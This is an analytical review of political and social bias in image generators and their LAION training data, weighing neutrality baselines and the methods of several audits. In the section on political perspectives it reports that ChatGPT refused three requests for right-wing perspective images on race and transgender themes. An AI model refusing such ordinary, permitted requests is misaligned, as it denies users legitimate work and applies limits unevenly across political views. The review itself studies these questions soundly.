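A third baseline is the training corpus. It is the right one for testing whether a model exaggerates what it learned, but it is a poor definition of neutrality because the captions may themselves be slanted. A fourth is a balance of viewpoints, which resembles what Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, or presenting all the reasonable views on a question. A fifth judges a picture by whether it matches what the user had in mind. The table applies all five to four prompts.

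| Baseline | "An immigrant" | "A protest" | "A terrorist" | "Capitalism" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's frequencies | Mostly people at home, at work or at school | Mostly peaceful gatherings | Depends on whose list of terrorists one uses | Nothing obvious to count |
| The corpus's frequencies | Probably many border crossings and camps | Probably more clashes than in reality, because clashes make news | Whatever people and groups the captions call terrorist | Probably many cartoons and other arguments |
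| Equal shares | As many women as men, and as many people from each region | As many marches for each cause | As many people from each ideology or religion | No groups to equalise until someone lists them |
| Balance between viewpoints | Immigration as a benefit and as a strain | Protest as a civic right and as disorder | People whom some call terrorists and others call freedom fighters | Prosperity and exploitation |
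| The user's intention | A grandmother, for a family history | The march that an article describes | A masked villain, for a thriller | Whatever point the user wants to make |

The first difficulty in defining a neutral image of "an immigrant" is deciding what to count. A person may cross a border once and then live in the new country for forty years, so a random sample of moments from immigrants' lives would contain hardly any crossings. Baselines that count only demographic groups miss much of what makes a picture loaded, because a generator could draw equal numbers of women and men, from every region of the world, and still put all of them behind barbed wire.

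For the prompt "a protest", balancing viewpoints conflicts with showing protests as they usually are. If most protests are peaceful, a set of images that gives equal space to civic duty and disorder will show far more disorder than real protests involve. Fisher and colleagues warn that equal treatment can make a less credible view look as sound as its rival. But the experiment with the protest video suggests that counting peaceful protests isn't politically neutral either, because people with different values may disagree about which protests were peaceful.

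"Terrorist" is already a condemnation, so an image of one is not loaded just because the figure looks menacing. The slant can come from features the word leaves open, such as religion or skin colour. A neutral set of images might match the real proportions of these features among terrorists, but someone would first have to decide who counts as a terrorist, and governments change their minds about that. Nelson Mandela was on a US terrorism watch list until 2008. Showing every religion equally often would avoid singling one out, but it would ignore the real proportions, whatever they are.

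A designer could give equal space to banks, shops, factories and slums in images of "capitalism", but people who disagree about capitalism would also disagree about that list. Viewpoint balance and the user's intention are the most useful baselines.

Since no baseline works for every prompt, anyone who claims that a generator is slanted should say which baseline they are using. The claim is stronger if the images depart from several baselines. For example, a generator that nearly always drew toy soldiers in ruins for "Toys in Iraq" would depart both from what children in Iraq play with and from any reasonable balance of views about the country.

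### Following the user's intention or challenging it

Simply following the user's intention has several advantages. The user knows what the picture is for, can ask for changes and decides whether to publish it. A developer who overrides the request has to guess at all of this. Google's Gemini, for example, drew public criticism for adding racial diversity to historical scenes. Fisher and colleagues discuss a similar policy, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors the user's leanings. They say it gives users more control but may also reinforce their biases.

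But users often have no intention about the features that matter. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who asked for "the constitutional convention" and got delegates who were all sitting down. The participant then tried to make them stand, and remarked that the question had not come up before. The rule "follow the user" gives a generator no guidance on such a point until the user has seen a picture.

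Shaw and colleagues propose having users choose between rival interpretations of a prompt before the system makes full-sized images. They borrow the idea from agonistic pluralism, the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe's theory that democracies should give conflict a productive outlet instead of trying to eliminate it. Their "agonistic" interface searches Wikipedia for pages related to the prompt and keeps the 20 most controversial, measured by the number of edits per editor. A language model then writes interpretations that challenge what an average person would imagine, each with a source and a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...".

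The researchers compared this interface with three others. Each of 29 students chose a subject, made a collage of ten images with a plain interface, and then tried to improve it with the other three in varying order. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

| Interface | What it does with the prompt | Made users rethink their mental picture | Sense of control | Added images that users already had in mind |
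|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Draws it as typed | 2.03 | 3.03 | 98% |
| Diverse | Adds varied ancestry and gender without asking | 1.48 | 2.59 | 95% |
| Reformulative | Suggests more detailed versions | 1.93 | 3.79 | 90% |
| Agonistic | Offers contested interpretations | 2.97 | 3.90 | 67% |

One participant who asked for an image of the signing of the Declaration of Independence also saw Haiti's declaration and realised that many countries have one. Participants gave diversity as a reason for adding 45% of their images with the agonistic interface, compared with 24% with the interface that added diversity automatically. Several participants found the automatic version inaccurate or insincere.

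The agonistic interface was designed to challenge assumptions, so it unsurprisingly did best on a measure of rethinking. Nobody measured whether the collages became more balanced. A system that selects the most controversial pages may also make a subject look more disputed than it is. The students all came from one American university. They had an hour to think about ten pictures, but someone who needs an illustration in two minutes may not want to read about 20 controversies.

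The reformulative interface, which helps users describe what they want in more detail, did about as well on control and on how appropriate its output seemed. Users who see a rival interpretation can also still reject it. One participant working on "an Arab person" saw a picture of a Sudanese Arab and said the collage ought to represent that identity, but left the picture out because it felt unfamiliar.

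## What generators draw for political and everyday prompts

In most audits of image generators, researchers ask a model many times for a picture of, say, a doctor or a criminal and count how many of the results show women or people with dark skin. For *Unveiling Bias* (2025), Cordero, Zhao and colleagues had reviewers sort 2,800 DALL-E 3 images by race and gender. Such counts can reveal a stereotype, but they don't measure whether a refugee looks helpless or a government looks benevolent. Far fewer studies examine these portrayals. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) notes that researchers have not extended most methods of detecting bias in images to politics.

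The studies that do measure politics or emotion each use a different method, and some of their headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Political labels

For *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated about 16,000 images on 160 topics, from occupations to family life, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Flux-1. They collected another 8,000 from Google image search using the same prompts. Human labellers recorded the apparent gender, race, age and body type of the people shown. Prompts about ideologies had the form "a photo of a communist person". The table gives some of the results in per cent, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 first and Flux-1 second.

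| Label | White | Middle Eastern | Male | Overweight | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 64 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 66 / 100 | 0 / 40 | 74 / 10 |
| Republican | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 100 | 26 / 100 | 74 / 100 |
| Fascist | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 50 | 100 / 80 |
| Communist | 20 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 96 / 100 | 50 / 90 | 88 / 70 |
| Religious | 66 / 80 | 30 / 20 | 96 / 100 | 22 / 70 | 84 / 100 |
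| Terrorist | 0 / 33 | 98 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 50 / not given | 44 / 50 |

Porikli and Porikli write that more than 90% of the "terrorist" images showed Middle Eastern people in both models, but their own table gives 67% for Flux-1. The figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 98%, so its images included almost no one from elsewhere, although members of the IRA and the Tamil Tigers and the Oklahoma City bomber have also been called terrorists.

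Body type also varied with ideology. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 26% of Republicans and no Democrats as overweight. Age doesn't explain the difference, since 74% of each group were seniors. Age might explain it in Flux-1, where all of the Republicans but only 10% of the Democrats were seniors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also seems to associate being overweight with negative traits. It drew overweight people in 29% of the images for negative traits such as "ignorant" and in 7% of those for positive traits such as "smart". Part of that gap comes from including "fit" among the positive traits.

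There are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. A "democratic person" could be anyone who believes in democracy, and a "republican person" could be anyone who opposes a monarchy. Nearly all the Flux-1 percentages for ideologies are multiples of 10, which suggests that some are based on only 10 or 20 images. Porikli and Porikli report no measure of how well the labellers agreed, and they give no Google figures for the ideologies to compare with the models' results.

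When the prompt praised a place, as in "a beautiful town", 99% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images looked Western, compared with about 62% of the Google images. When the prompt was negative, as in "slum", 33% looked Western and 37% looked African. The model has evidently learned to associate praise with the West more strongly than Google does.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a similar pattern in its images of families. White people appeared in 90% of the images for positive descriptions such as "a loving family", but in only 29% for negative ones such as "a divorced family". In the newer Flux-1 the figures were 90% and 95%, and the contrast disappeared only because the model drew nearly everyone as white.

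### Which side the default picture resembles

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, tried to measure directly which side of an argument a picture favours, which labelling the people in it cannot show. They took 19 themes from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In early 2024 they asked ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 to generate images, for three pictures of each theme, from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, then scored how similar the general picture was to each of the other two, from 0% to 100%.

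On average, the general picture scored 24 points closer to the left-wing picture than to the right-wing one. For government size and services, its similarity scores were 75% with the left-wing picture and 30% with the right-wing one. The general and left-wing pictures were colourful and showed a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing picture was a sombre black-and-white scene of an oppressive state and a poor population. For US military supremacy, the general picture was closer to the right-wing one, scoring 85% against 20% for the left-wing one. The general and right-wing pictures both showed aircraft carriers and fighter jets, while the left-wing picture showed a mechanical Grim Reaper and people protesting for peace.

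The direction therefore depends on the theme, and "left-leaning" describes only the average. ChatGPT's short essays on the same 19 themes were also mixed. Motoki and colleagues found that the general version was closer to the left on 13, closer to the right on four and equally close to both on two.

The image test used only one picture for each theme and perspective, and a second attempt at "government size" might have produced a different scene. The scoring is also a weakness, because a model rated the pictures' messages and no panel of people checked the scores. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of visual metonymy, even the best vision-language model was much worse than people at working out what a picture conveys. As a check, Motoki and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro to compare the written prompts that ChatGPT had sent to DALL-E 3. This comparison gave a similar average gap of 26 points,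 but its results conflicted with GPT-4V's on three themes, including military supremacy.

It is also unclear how close to the left a neutral picture should be. The same study found that real Americans, on average, answered Pew's questions more like left-wing respondents than right-wing ones, so a default picture that resembles the left-wing version might match public opinion on some themes. ChatGPT's quiz answers were further left than the public's, which is evidence of a slant in its text. The pictures can't be compared with public opinion in the same way, because nobody asked a sample of Americans what a picture of government services should look like.

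ChatGPT refused three of the requests, all for a right-wing perspective, on racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and transgender acceptance. It explained that the picture could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. The researchers then asked for a "moderate right-wing perspective" on these themes and used those pictures in the comparison. This change probably brought the pictures closer to the general ones, so it is unlikely to have created the gap.

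Refusals matter to users who want to illustrate a conservative argument, but they are weak evidence about web captions, because developers can train or instruct a chatbot to turn down requests. The slant in the pictures may not come from captions either. When GPT-4 compared the prompts that ChatGPT wrote for DALL-E 3, it picked the same side for every theme as GPT-4V had picked from the pictures. Much of the slant was therefore already in the prompts.

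### News illustrations

Newspapers have begun to use generated pictures, and several French titles, including *Le Monde*, have adopted image generators. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for 1,200 images on seven subjects: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the war in Gaza. Coders classed each image's framing as positive if people looked strong or hopeful, negative if they looked like helpless victims, and neutral if they were in an everyday setting without strong emotion. Of the images coded for framing, 55% were negative, 25% positive and 20% neutral.

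The 55% figure covers all 300 prompts, only 35 of which were neutral, so it doesn't measure how often DALL-E 3 answers a neutral news prompt with a negative picture. Another 35 prompts deliberately contained a frame, and the other 230 were "counter-prompts", which Elhosary wrote to correct or explore what the earlier pictures had shown. For instance, after "poor person" produced distressed black men, the next prompts were "poor Western person" and "poor resilient Western person". A different set of counter-prompts would change the figure. Elhosary also acknowledges that some of the negativity may come from the subjects themselves, which are distressing.

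The number of images also overstates the evidence, because DALL-E 3 made four nearly identical images for each prompt. The 1,200 images therefore contain little more information than 300 would, and the effective sample for neutral prompts is closer to 35 than to 140. The coders agreed well when they repeated a tenth of the work, but that doesn't make up for the small number of independent images.

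Pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two are more informative. "Syrian refugee crisis" produced a shaggy-haired man holding a child in a dusty place, and "Ukrainian refugee crisis" produced a mother in a clean, orderly scene with few signs of suffering. Part of this contrast is realistic, because Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving and many of its refugees were mothers with children. The difference between dust and cleanliness is harder to justify, since both groups fled bombed cities and both include people who ended up in camps and others who ended up in flats.

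Adding the word "hopeful" to a prompt for a poor family in a food line changed the race of the people in the picture. The family was at first dark-skinned, in tattered clothes and dull surroundings, but became lighter-skinned, well groomed and blue-eyed when the prompt called it hopeful. This is only one example, but the association resembles the one that Porikli and Porikli found between praise and Western places.

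Some features persisted even when the prompt excluded them. Elhosary tried repeatedly to get a picture of hostages in Gaza without guns from DALL-E 3, but the closest result still showed a gun, pointed at the ground. When the prompt was for Western terrorists, the people looked Western and less threatening, but some pictures still included a black-and-white keffiyeh, a scarf that many people associate with Palestinians.

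A smaller study, co-written by Markou, examined 28 pictures of the 2023 Israel-Hamas conflict generated by DALL-E and DeepAI, and found that they repeated the conventions of war photography. The sample is too small to estimate how common those conventions are.

### Measuring pleasantness

The news study relied on people to decide what was negative. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, automated this by adapting the association test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had used on word vectors. The new version compares pictures with pictures. For flowers, it needs three sets of images from the same generator: neutral ones from "a photo of" a flower, pleasant ones from the same prompt with pleasant words added, and unpleasant ones with unpleasant words added. CLIP turns every image into an embedding. As in the word test, the score of a neutral picture, Asc, is its average cosine similarity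 to the pleasant pictures minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. The test does the same for a second subject, such as insects, and compares the two averages:

d = (mean Asc for flowers − mean Asc for insects) / s

The standard deviation s measures how much the scores vary among pictures. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 or more is large. To find out whether chance could explain a difference, Wang and colleagues shuffled the two subjects' pictures 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by more than the real ones. That share is the p-value. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where a positive d means that the first subject is closer to pleasant:

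| First subject | Second subject | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| Straight people | Gay people | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| European American names | African American names | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Light skin | Dark skin | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Judaism | Christianity | −0.10 | 0.442 |

The result for sexuality is the most worrying. Pictures from a neutral prompt about gay people looked more like the model's unpleasant versions than the equivalent pictures of straight people did. The results for race don't form a clear pattern. The effect for names is small enough to be chance. The effect for skin colour is large, but pictures of people with dark skin were closer to the pleasant versions, which is the opposite of the usual finding in people. Wang and colleagues ran eight tests in all, including two about gender, so a cautious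 significance threshold for each would be about 0.006 instead of 0.05, and the skin colour result would miss it.

Viewers also may not notice a difference with a large d. The average scores for straight and gay people differed by only 0.033 on a cosine scale from −1 to 1. The d is large because the scores vary little from picture to picture, so d measures how consistent a difference is more than how noticeable it is.

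To see whether people agree with the scores, the researchers showed three students sets of 20 neutral pictures and asked which attribute fitted each picture better. The students chose "pleasant" for all the flowers, 15% of the insects, 90% of the instruments and 5% of the weapons. Across these and the gender tests, the rankings from the students' answers and from the scores agreed moderately (a Kendall's τ of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the students may have been judging the objects more than the way the model drew them, since they already knew, for example, that guns are unpleasant. They did not judge the pictures of religious, racial or sexual groups, where a check would have been most useful.

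Another problem is that CLIP, like the generator, learned from captioned web images and may have picked up the same associations. If CLIP places ordinary pictures of gay couples near unpleasant pictures, the test will show a bias even in a generator that has none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether CLIP adds biases. Repeating the test with an image encoder trained without captions would help settle this.

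### Fear in pictures whose prompts express none

In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain (2024) asked whether generated images are more negative than their prompts. They used 10,000 prompt-image pairs from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real users gave Stable Diffusion and the images it produced. They labelled the emotions in the prompts with one classifier and those in the images with another, then merged the labels into six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

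The picture expressed fear in about 60% of cases when the prompt did (the true positive rate) and in nearly 40% when the prompt did not (the false positive rate). Fear in the prompt therefore raised the rate of fearful pictures by about 20 points. Both rates were highest for fear and second highest for joy. For the other four emotions, the false positive rate was below 10%.

A false positive rate of 40% has a large effect because most prompts do not express fear. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 prompts do. Those 50 would produce 30 fearful pictures and the other 950 would produce 380, so only 30 of the 410 fearful pictures would come from prompts that expressed fear.

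The most serious objection is that the labels for prompts and pictures hardly correlate. The highest correlation for any of the six emotions is 0.06, for fear. This is partly because few prompts are fearful, and even in the invented example the correlation would be only about 0.09. But the correlations are weak for every emotion, which suggests that the two classifiers may not be measuring the same thing. The text classifier learned from Reddit comments, in which people often say how they feel, while prompts mostly list things to draw. "An abandoned hospital at night" expresses no fear, but a faithful picture of it would probably be frightening, and the method would count that picture as a false positive.

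The image classifier also has no neutral option, so it has to assign one of eight emotions even to a picture of a plain chair. Mehta and Buntain therefore tested whether it defaults to fear when an image has no clear emotion. On photographs that people had already labelled, its average false positive rate was below 20% for every emotion, and on images of random noise it predicted joy too often. They also checked 200 of its labels by hand and accepted 86%. The classifier's errors probably don't explain the whole 40%, but it may perform worse on the fantasy scenes and dramatic portraits that many Stable Diffusion users wanted, which are unlike the photographs and random noise used in the tests.

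The researchers later gave 3,000 of the prompts to GPT-Image-1.5, a more recent OpenAI model. It produced only 1,642 pictures, because OpenAI's moderation rules blocked many prompts, often ones that named real people. The researchers gave the 1,642 prompts that had produced pictures to Stable Diffusion XL as well. Fear had the highest true and false positive rates in both models, as it had in the original data.

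Mehta and Buntain take this as a sign of a general bias, which they suspect comes from frightening images in the training data, although they did not examine that data. The agreement among the models is weaker support than it looks, because all three tests used the same two classifiers and prompts from the same collection, so an error in the classifiers would appear in all three. People could settle this by rating the prompts and the pictures on one scale, or by rating human illustrations of the same prompts.

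### Photos, storyboards and comics from current models

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and found that general-purpose ones were becoming less biased. But they asked for pictures of 100 random objects, and one of their measures counted things in a picture that the prompt had not mentioned. For example, a tree in the background of a requested apple adds to the model's bias score. The trend therefore reflects how literally models follow a prompt, and it can't show whether newer models draw immigrants or protests with less of a slant.

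Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, studied more recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image. (This is a different team from the Park and colleagues who compared text encoders.) Each of their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, describes two people without saying which of them has a certain trait or role. One prompt describes a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help with an event. The models drew each situation as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. An annotator recorded whether each result followed the stereotype, reversed it or left it unclear who was meant.

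Across four models from OpenAI and Google, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park, Min and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypical interpretations. Their figures also allow a different reading once the reversed stereotypes are included. The table shows the results for English prompts. I calculated the third column by subtracting the published shares in the other two from 100%.

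| Model and format | Followed the stereotype | Reversed it | Left it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, photo | 18% | 15% | 68% |
| GPT-Image-2, storyboard | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-Image-2, comic | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image, photo | 17% | 10% | 72% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image, storyboard | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image, comic | 45% | 36% | 19% |

Comics contained more stereotypes than photos, and also more reversals, largely because they left fewer cases open. A photo can show a truck driver and an optometrist side by side without showing either one failing, but a comic about a failure has to assign that role to someone. When GPT-Image-2 did assign the role, it followed the stereotype in 48% of comics and 55% of photos. For the Gemini model, the figures were 55% and 63%. With Korean prompts, both models followed the stereotype in 57% to 58% of the comics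 that assigned the role. Each percentage is based on fewer than 70 images, so the differences are too small to rank the formats or the languages. An even split can also result from strong stereotypes about some groups and deliberate reversals for others.

Comics show why a character fails or needs help, which a count of roles misses. The truck driver failed to help because of confusion or incompetence, but the optometrist had an excuse, such as a busy schedule. Both characters have the same role, yet only the truck driver is at fault. A blind person relied on others for practical help with everyday tasks, while a female nurse who relied on others looked emotionally weak or dependent on a man. A single photo could hardly convey these reasons, so there is a good case for including comics when auditing a model for attitudes.

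Some of the comics appear to be attempts to avoid bias, but not all succeed. In one, according to the narration, a man did not get a job "not only because of his facial tattoos", wording that acknowledges the prejudice but plays it down. Others end with a moral, such as one in which an unfriendly Christian neighbour makes peace with a Buddhist.

Two older open models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, did not assign the role in 93.6% of cases, often because they failed to draw the people and events in the prompt at all. A low bias score can therefore mean either that a model is fair or that it can't follow instructions, and a comparison between old and new models has to separate the two.

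Park, Min and colleagues left out five categories, including political orientation, because they considered them too hard to show in a picture or had them in only one language. The closest they came to politics was a North Korean defector, whom the models repeatedly drew in worn-out or military-style clothes. The tests of political labels and perspectives described above used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Flux-1 and DALL-E 3, which all have newer successors.

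## What audits found in the captions and their sources

LAION publishes its datasets, so researchers can search them for the attitudes that appear in generated pictures. Since 2021, researchers have counted the websites that supplied the images, searched the captions for hateful text and labelled the people shown. Most of this work concerns race, gender and pornography. The best evidence on politics comes from studies of how newspapers choose pictures.

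### Shops, stock photos and headlines

Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the programmer Simon Willison and the blogger Andy Baio built a search engine for part of its training data. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, explains that they used 12,096,835 images that LAION's model of attractiveness had given a score of at least 6. That is about 0.5% of the English-language set. Five web addresses supplied 22% of the sample:

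| Address of the image | Type of site | Images | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.pinimg.com | Pinterest, where users collect pictures | 1,043,949 | 8.6% |
| render.fineartamerica.com | A shop for art prints | 601,106 | 5.0% |
| us.123rf.com | A stock-photo agency | 497,244 | 4.1% |
| cdn.shopify.com | Online shops | 241,632 | 2.0% |
| photos.smugmug.com | A site where photographers store and sell pictures | 225,582 | 1.9% |

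Almost half of the images came from only 100 domains, according to 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI*.

No news organisation is among the top five sites, but a sample selected for attractiveness can't show how much news the whole set contains. A wedding portrait is more likely to score 6 for attractiveness than a photograph of a bombed street. Pinterest supplied 8.6% of this sample but less than 3% of LAION-5B, so the selection probably changed the mix of sites considerably. The counts also refer to the server that stores the image, which may not be where the caption was written, since a blogger can write alt text for a picture stored on Pinterest.

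Different sites describe pictures in different ways. A shop names its product and often praises it. A stock-photo agency sells to people who want to illustrate an idea, so its captions may include words like "success" or "loneliness" as well as what the picture shows. Other stock captions are plain descriptions, such as "Garden center worker selling potted flower", which Buschek and Thorp found in LAION-5B. News captions name people, places and events, and many of the events are bad. Some alt text is written to attract search traffic and consists of popular search terms that may have little to do with the picture.

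*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reviews earlier research that found file names, missing information and stereotyped descriptions in alt text. One study it cites found alt text in only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets. People who post pictures for their friends rarely write alt text, so a corpus built from it contains little of how they would describe the world.

A word's connotations can come from the mix of genres it appears in, as with "erupted" in sports reports and hard news. "Kitchen" probably gets much of its connotation from shop listings, and "Mosul", the name of an Iraqi city, from news reports.

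### Searching LAION-400M

When LAION released its first large collection in 2021, it also put up a search page, which Birhane and colleagues used to look up ordinary words. "Asian", "Nigerian" and "aunty" returned images from pornographic websites. "CEO" returned men but no women, and "terrorist" returned Middle Eastern men but nobody in Ku Klux Klan robes, as *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a summary of the audit, points out. The researchers also searched for "best president" and "worst president", but for these they published sample images and no counts.

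The search page used CLIP to match words with images, so its results combine associations in the data with those CLIP already had. To avoid this, the researchers also searched the captions directly. They found "Latina" in 37,769 captions, and in 28% of these cases the caption or the web address contained a word such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult". The same was true for 34% of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, and 16% of the 16,766 containing "nun".

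These percentages don't give the PMI, because the audit does not report how often the same words occur in other captions. The word list is also crude. "Adult" appears in listings for costumes, and if the program matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would match "photo" and "hotel". LAION's own image filter had rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be pornographic. The researchers take this as a sign that the filter is unreliable, but some of those pairs may have been harmless. The counts show that thousands of captions put these words beside sexual ones, but not how much stronger the association is for "Latina" than for other words for women.

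Birhane and colleagues also tested whether filtering by CLIP score would keep hostile captions. They paired an official portrait of Barack Obama with two captions. The first called him a former president of the United States and scored below 0.3, the cut-off for LAION-400M. The second repeated the false story that he was born in Kenya and called him an illegal president, and it scored above 0.3. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption about an astronaut scored 0.28 and one about a "smiling housewife" scored 0.31.

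CLIP's filter can evidently score an insulting caption above an accurate one. The examples don't show that it usually does, because the researchers wrote the captions to find such cases. The two Obama captions differ in specificity as well as hostility. The Kenya caption may have scored higher because it identified Obama better, since its story is about him alone and many men are former presidents. A friendly caption that was equally specific would test this.

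### Hateful text in a larger collection

Some developers of these datasets argued that bad captions would matter less as the collections grew, because good ones elsewhere would outweigh them. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, checked whether the share of hateful text changed between LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. They took 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and ran each through a classifier that gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Their hate content rate is the percentage of captions with at least one score above 0.5:

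hate content rate = 100 × (captions above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger set, an increase of about 15%, or 46 captions in every 100,000. The researchers report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. At the higher rate, the whole English set would contain about 8 million such captions.

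The increase is too consistent to be chance, but size may not have caused it. LAION used a lower CLIP cut-off for the larger collection, which may also have drawn on worse parts of the web. The researchers mention both as possible causes. To show that size was the cause, they would need to compare two collections of different sizes made in exactly the same way.

Much of what the classifier detects is sexual. About 6% of the captions beside images that LAION's filter rated unsafe scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of those beside images rated safe. Girrbach and colleagues, who later ran the classifier on all of LAION-400M, also found that it gave many of its highest scores to pornographic text. But the 2023 audit found some captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures, where a filter that checks only images would miss them.

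One caption that Birhane and colleagues print begins "Biden's Spending Will Go To Illegal Immigrants" and goes on to say that tax rises will destroy American jobs. It reads like a headline that a website reused as alt text. The classifier gave it 0.90 for hate but only 0.02 for targeting anyone. Readers would disagree about whether it is hateful, but it is clearly partisan. The classifier learned from tweets that people had labelled for hatred of women and immigrants, so it would probably give a low score to an equally partisan headline praising the same spending. A hate audit therefore can't measure which way political captions lean.

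*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by an overlapping team, tested 14 CLIP-type models trained on the two collections. The models matched portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs made for psychology experiments, with labels that included "human being" and "criminal". In the larger models, moving from 400 million to 2 billion training pairs raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% and 47%, respectively.

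Mozilla Foundation's *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), a press release about the study, states that the larger the dataset, the more likely a model is to classify people of colour as criminals. It omits that the smaller models showed the opposite trend. In the larger models, the effect can be big. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a preprint that overlaps with the study, reports that the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65, where the scores for all the labels add up to 1.

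The source of the training data may affect bias more than the amount does. Girrbach and colleagues describe a comparison by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver of models trained on data from either OpenAI or LAION, with 400 million image-text pairs in each case. The OpenAI model had the stronger racial bias, and the LAION model had the stronger gender bias. None of these tests of models can identify the captions responsible, because that requires knowing who is in the pictures.

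### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in every LAION-400M image they could still download. They did it in several steps:

1. An object detector drew a box around each person. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed well with human ones at that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million images.
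2. Three vision-language models labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers chose 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed and trained a smaller, faster classifier on most of them. (For about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, they accepted agreement between two models.)
3. For race and ethnicity, they first collected images whose captions contained a country or another word linked to one of seven groups. The same three models labelled 7 million of these boxes. A second classifier learned from boxes on which the models agreed with each other and with the word in the caption.
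4. The two classifiers labelled everyone else in the corpus.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes, and the race classifier on 87.4%. On two other datasets, the gender classifier agreed with human labels 95% and 90% of the time. Both held-out sets contain mostly people on whom the three models had already agreed, so they are easier than the corpus as a whole. The labels imitate human judgements of appearance, so they can't record how people identify themselves, and they have no category for non-binary people. More than half of the boxes got no race label because the picture gave too few clues.

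About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, four times as many as Black people, the second-largest racial group. The corpus contains comparatively few people from the Middle East, Latin America or Southeast Asia, so a modest number of news photographs could strongly affect what a model trained on it learns about them.

### Who appears beside words for crime

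The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime, including "thief", "terrorist", "fraud", "arrest" and "illegal". They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the corpus, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels. A change of +100% means that the group appears twice as often beside these words as expected. Since PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between actual and expected frequency, the published changes convert directly:

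| Group | Change beside crime words | Ratio to expected | PMI, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.61 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.36 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.36 |

The Middle Eastern figure of 1.6 bits is close to the 2 bits of the invented word whose captions had four times the expected share of negative words. A small group can have a PMI this high with few images. If a group makes up 3% of the corpus, a ratio of 3.06 means it makes up only 9% of the images with crime words. Large groups have less room to rise. If men make up half of the corpus, their PMI can't exceed 1 bit, and a 57% rise means they make up 79% of the images with crime words. The rough shares of each race in the corpus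 suggest that white people are still the largest group in the images with crime words, even after a 22% fall.

A person shown beside a crime word need not be a criminal. The list includes "assault", "prosecution" and "corruption", so the pictures may show victims, lawyers, or politicians who promise to fight corruption. "Terrorist" would match a report about people in Baghdad mourning the victims of a bomb. The count is still relevant to what a model may learn, because a model that learns from co-occurrence doesn't distinguish between these roles. But it is weak evidence that caption writers accuse Middle Eastern people of crimes three times as often as chance predicts.

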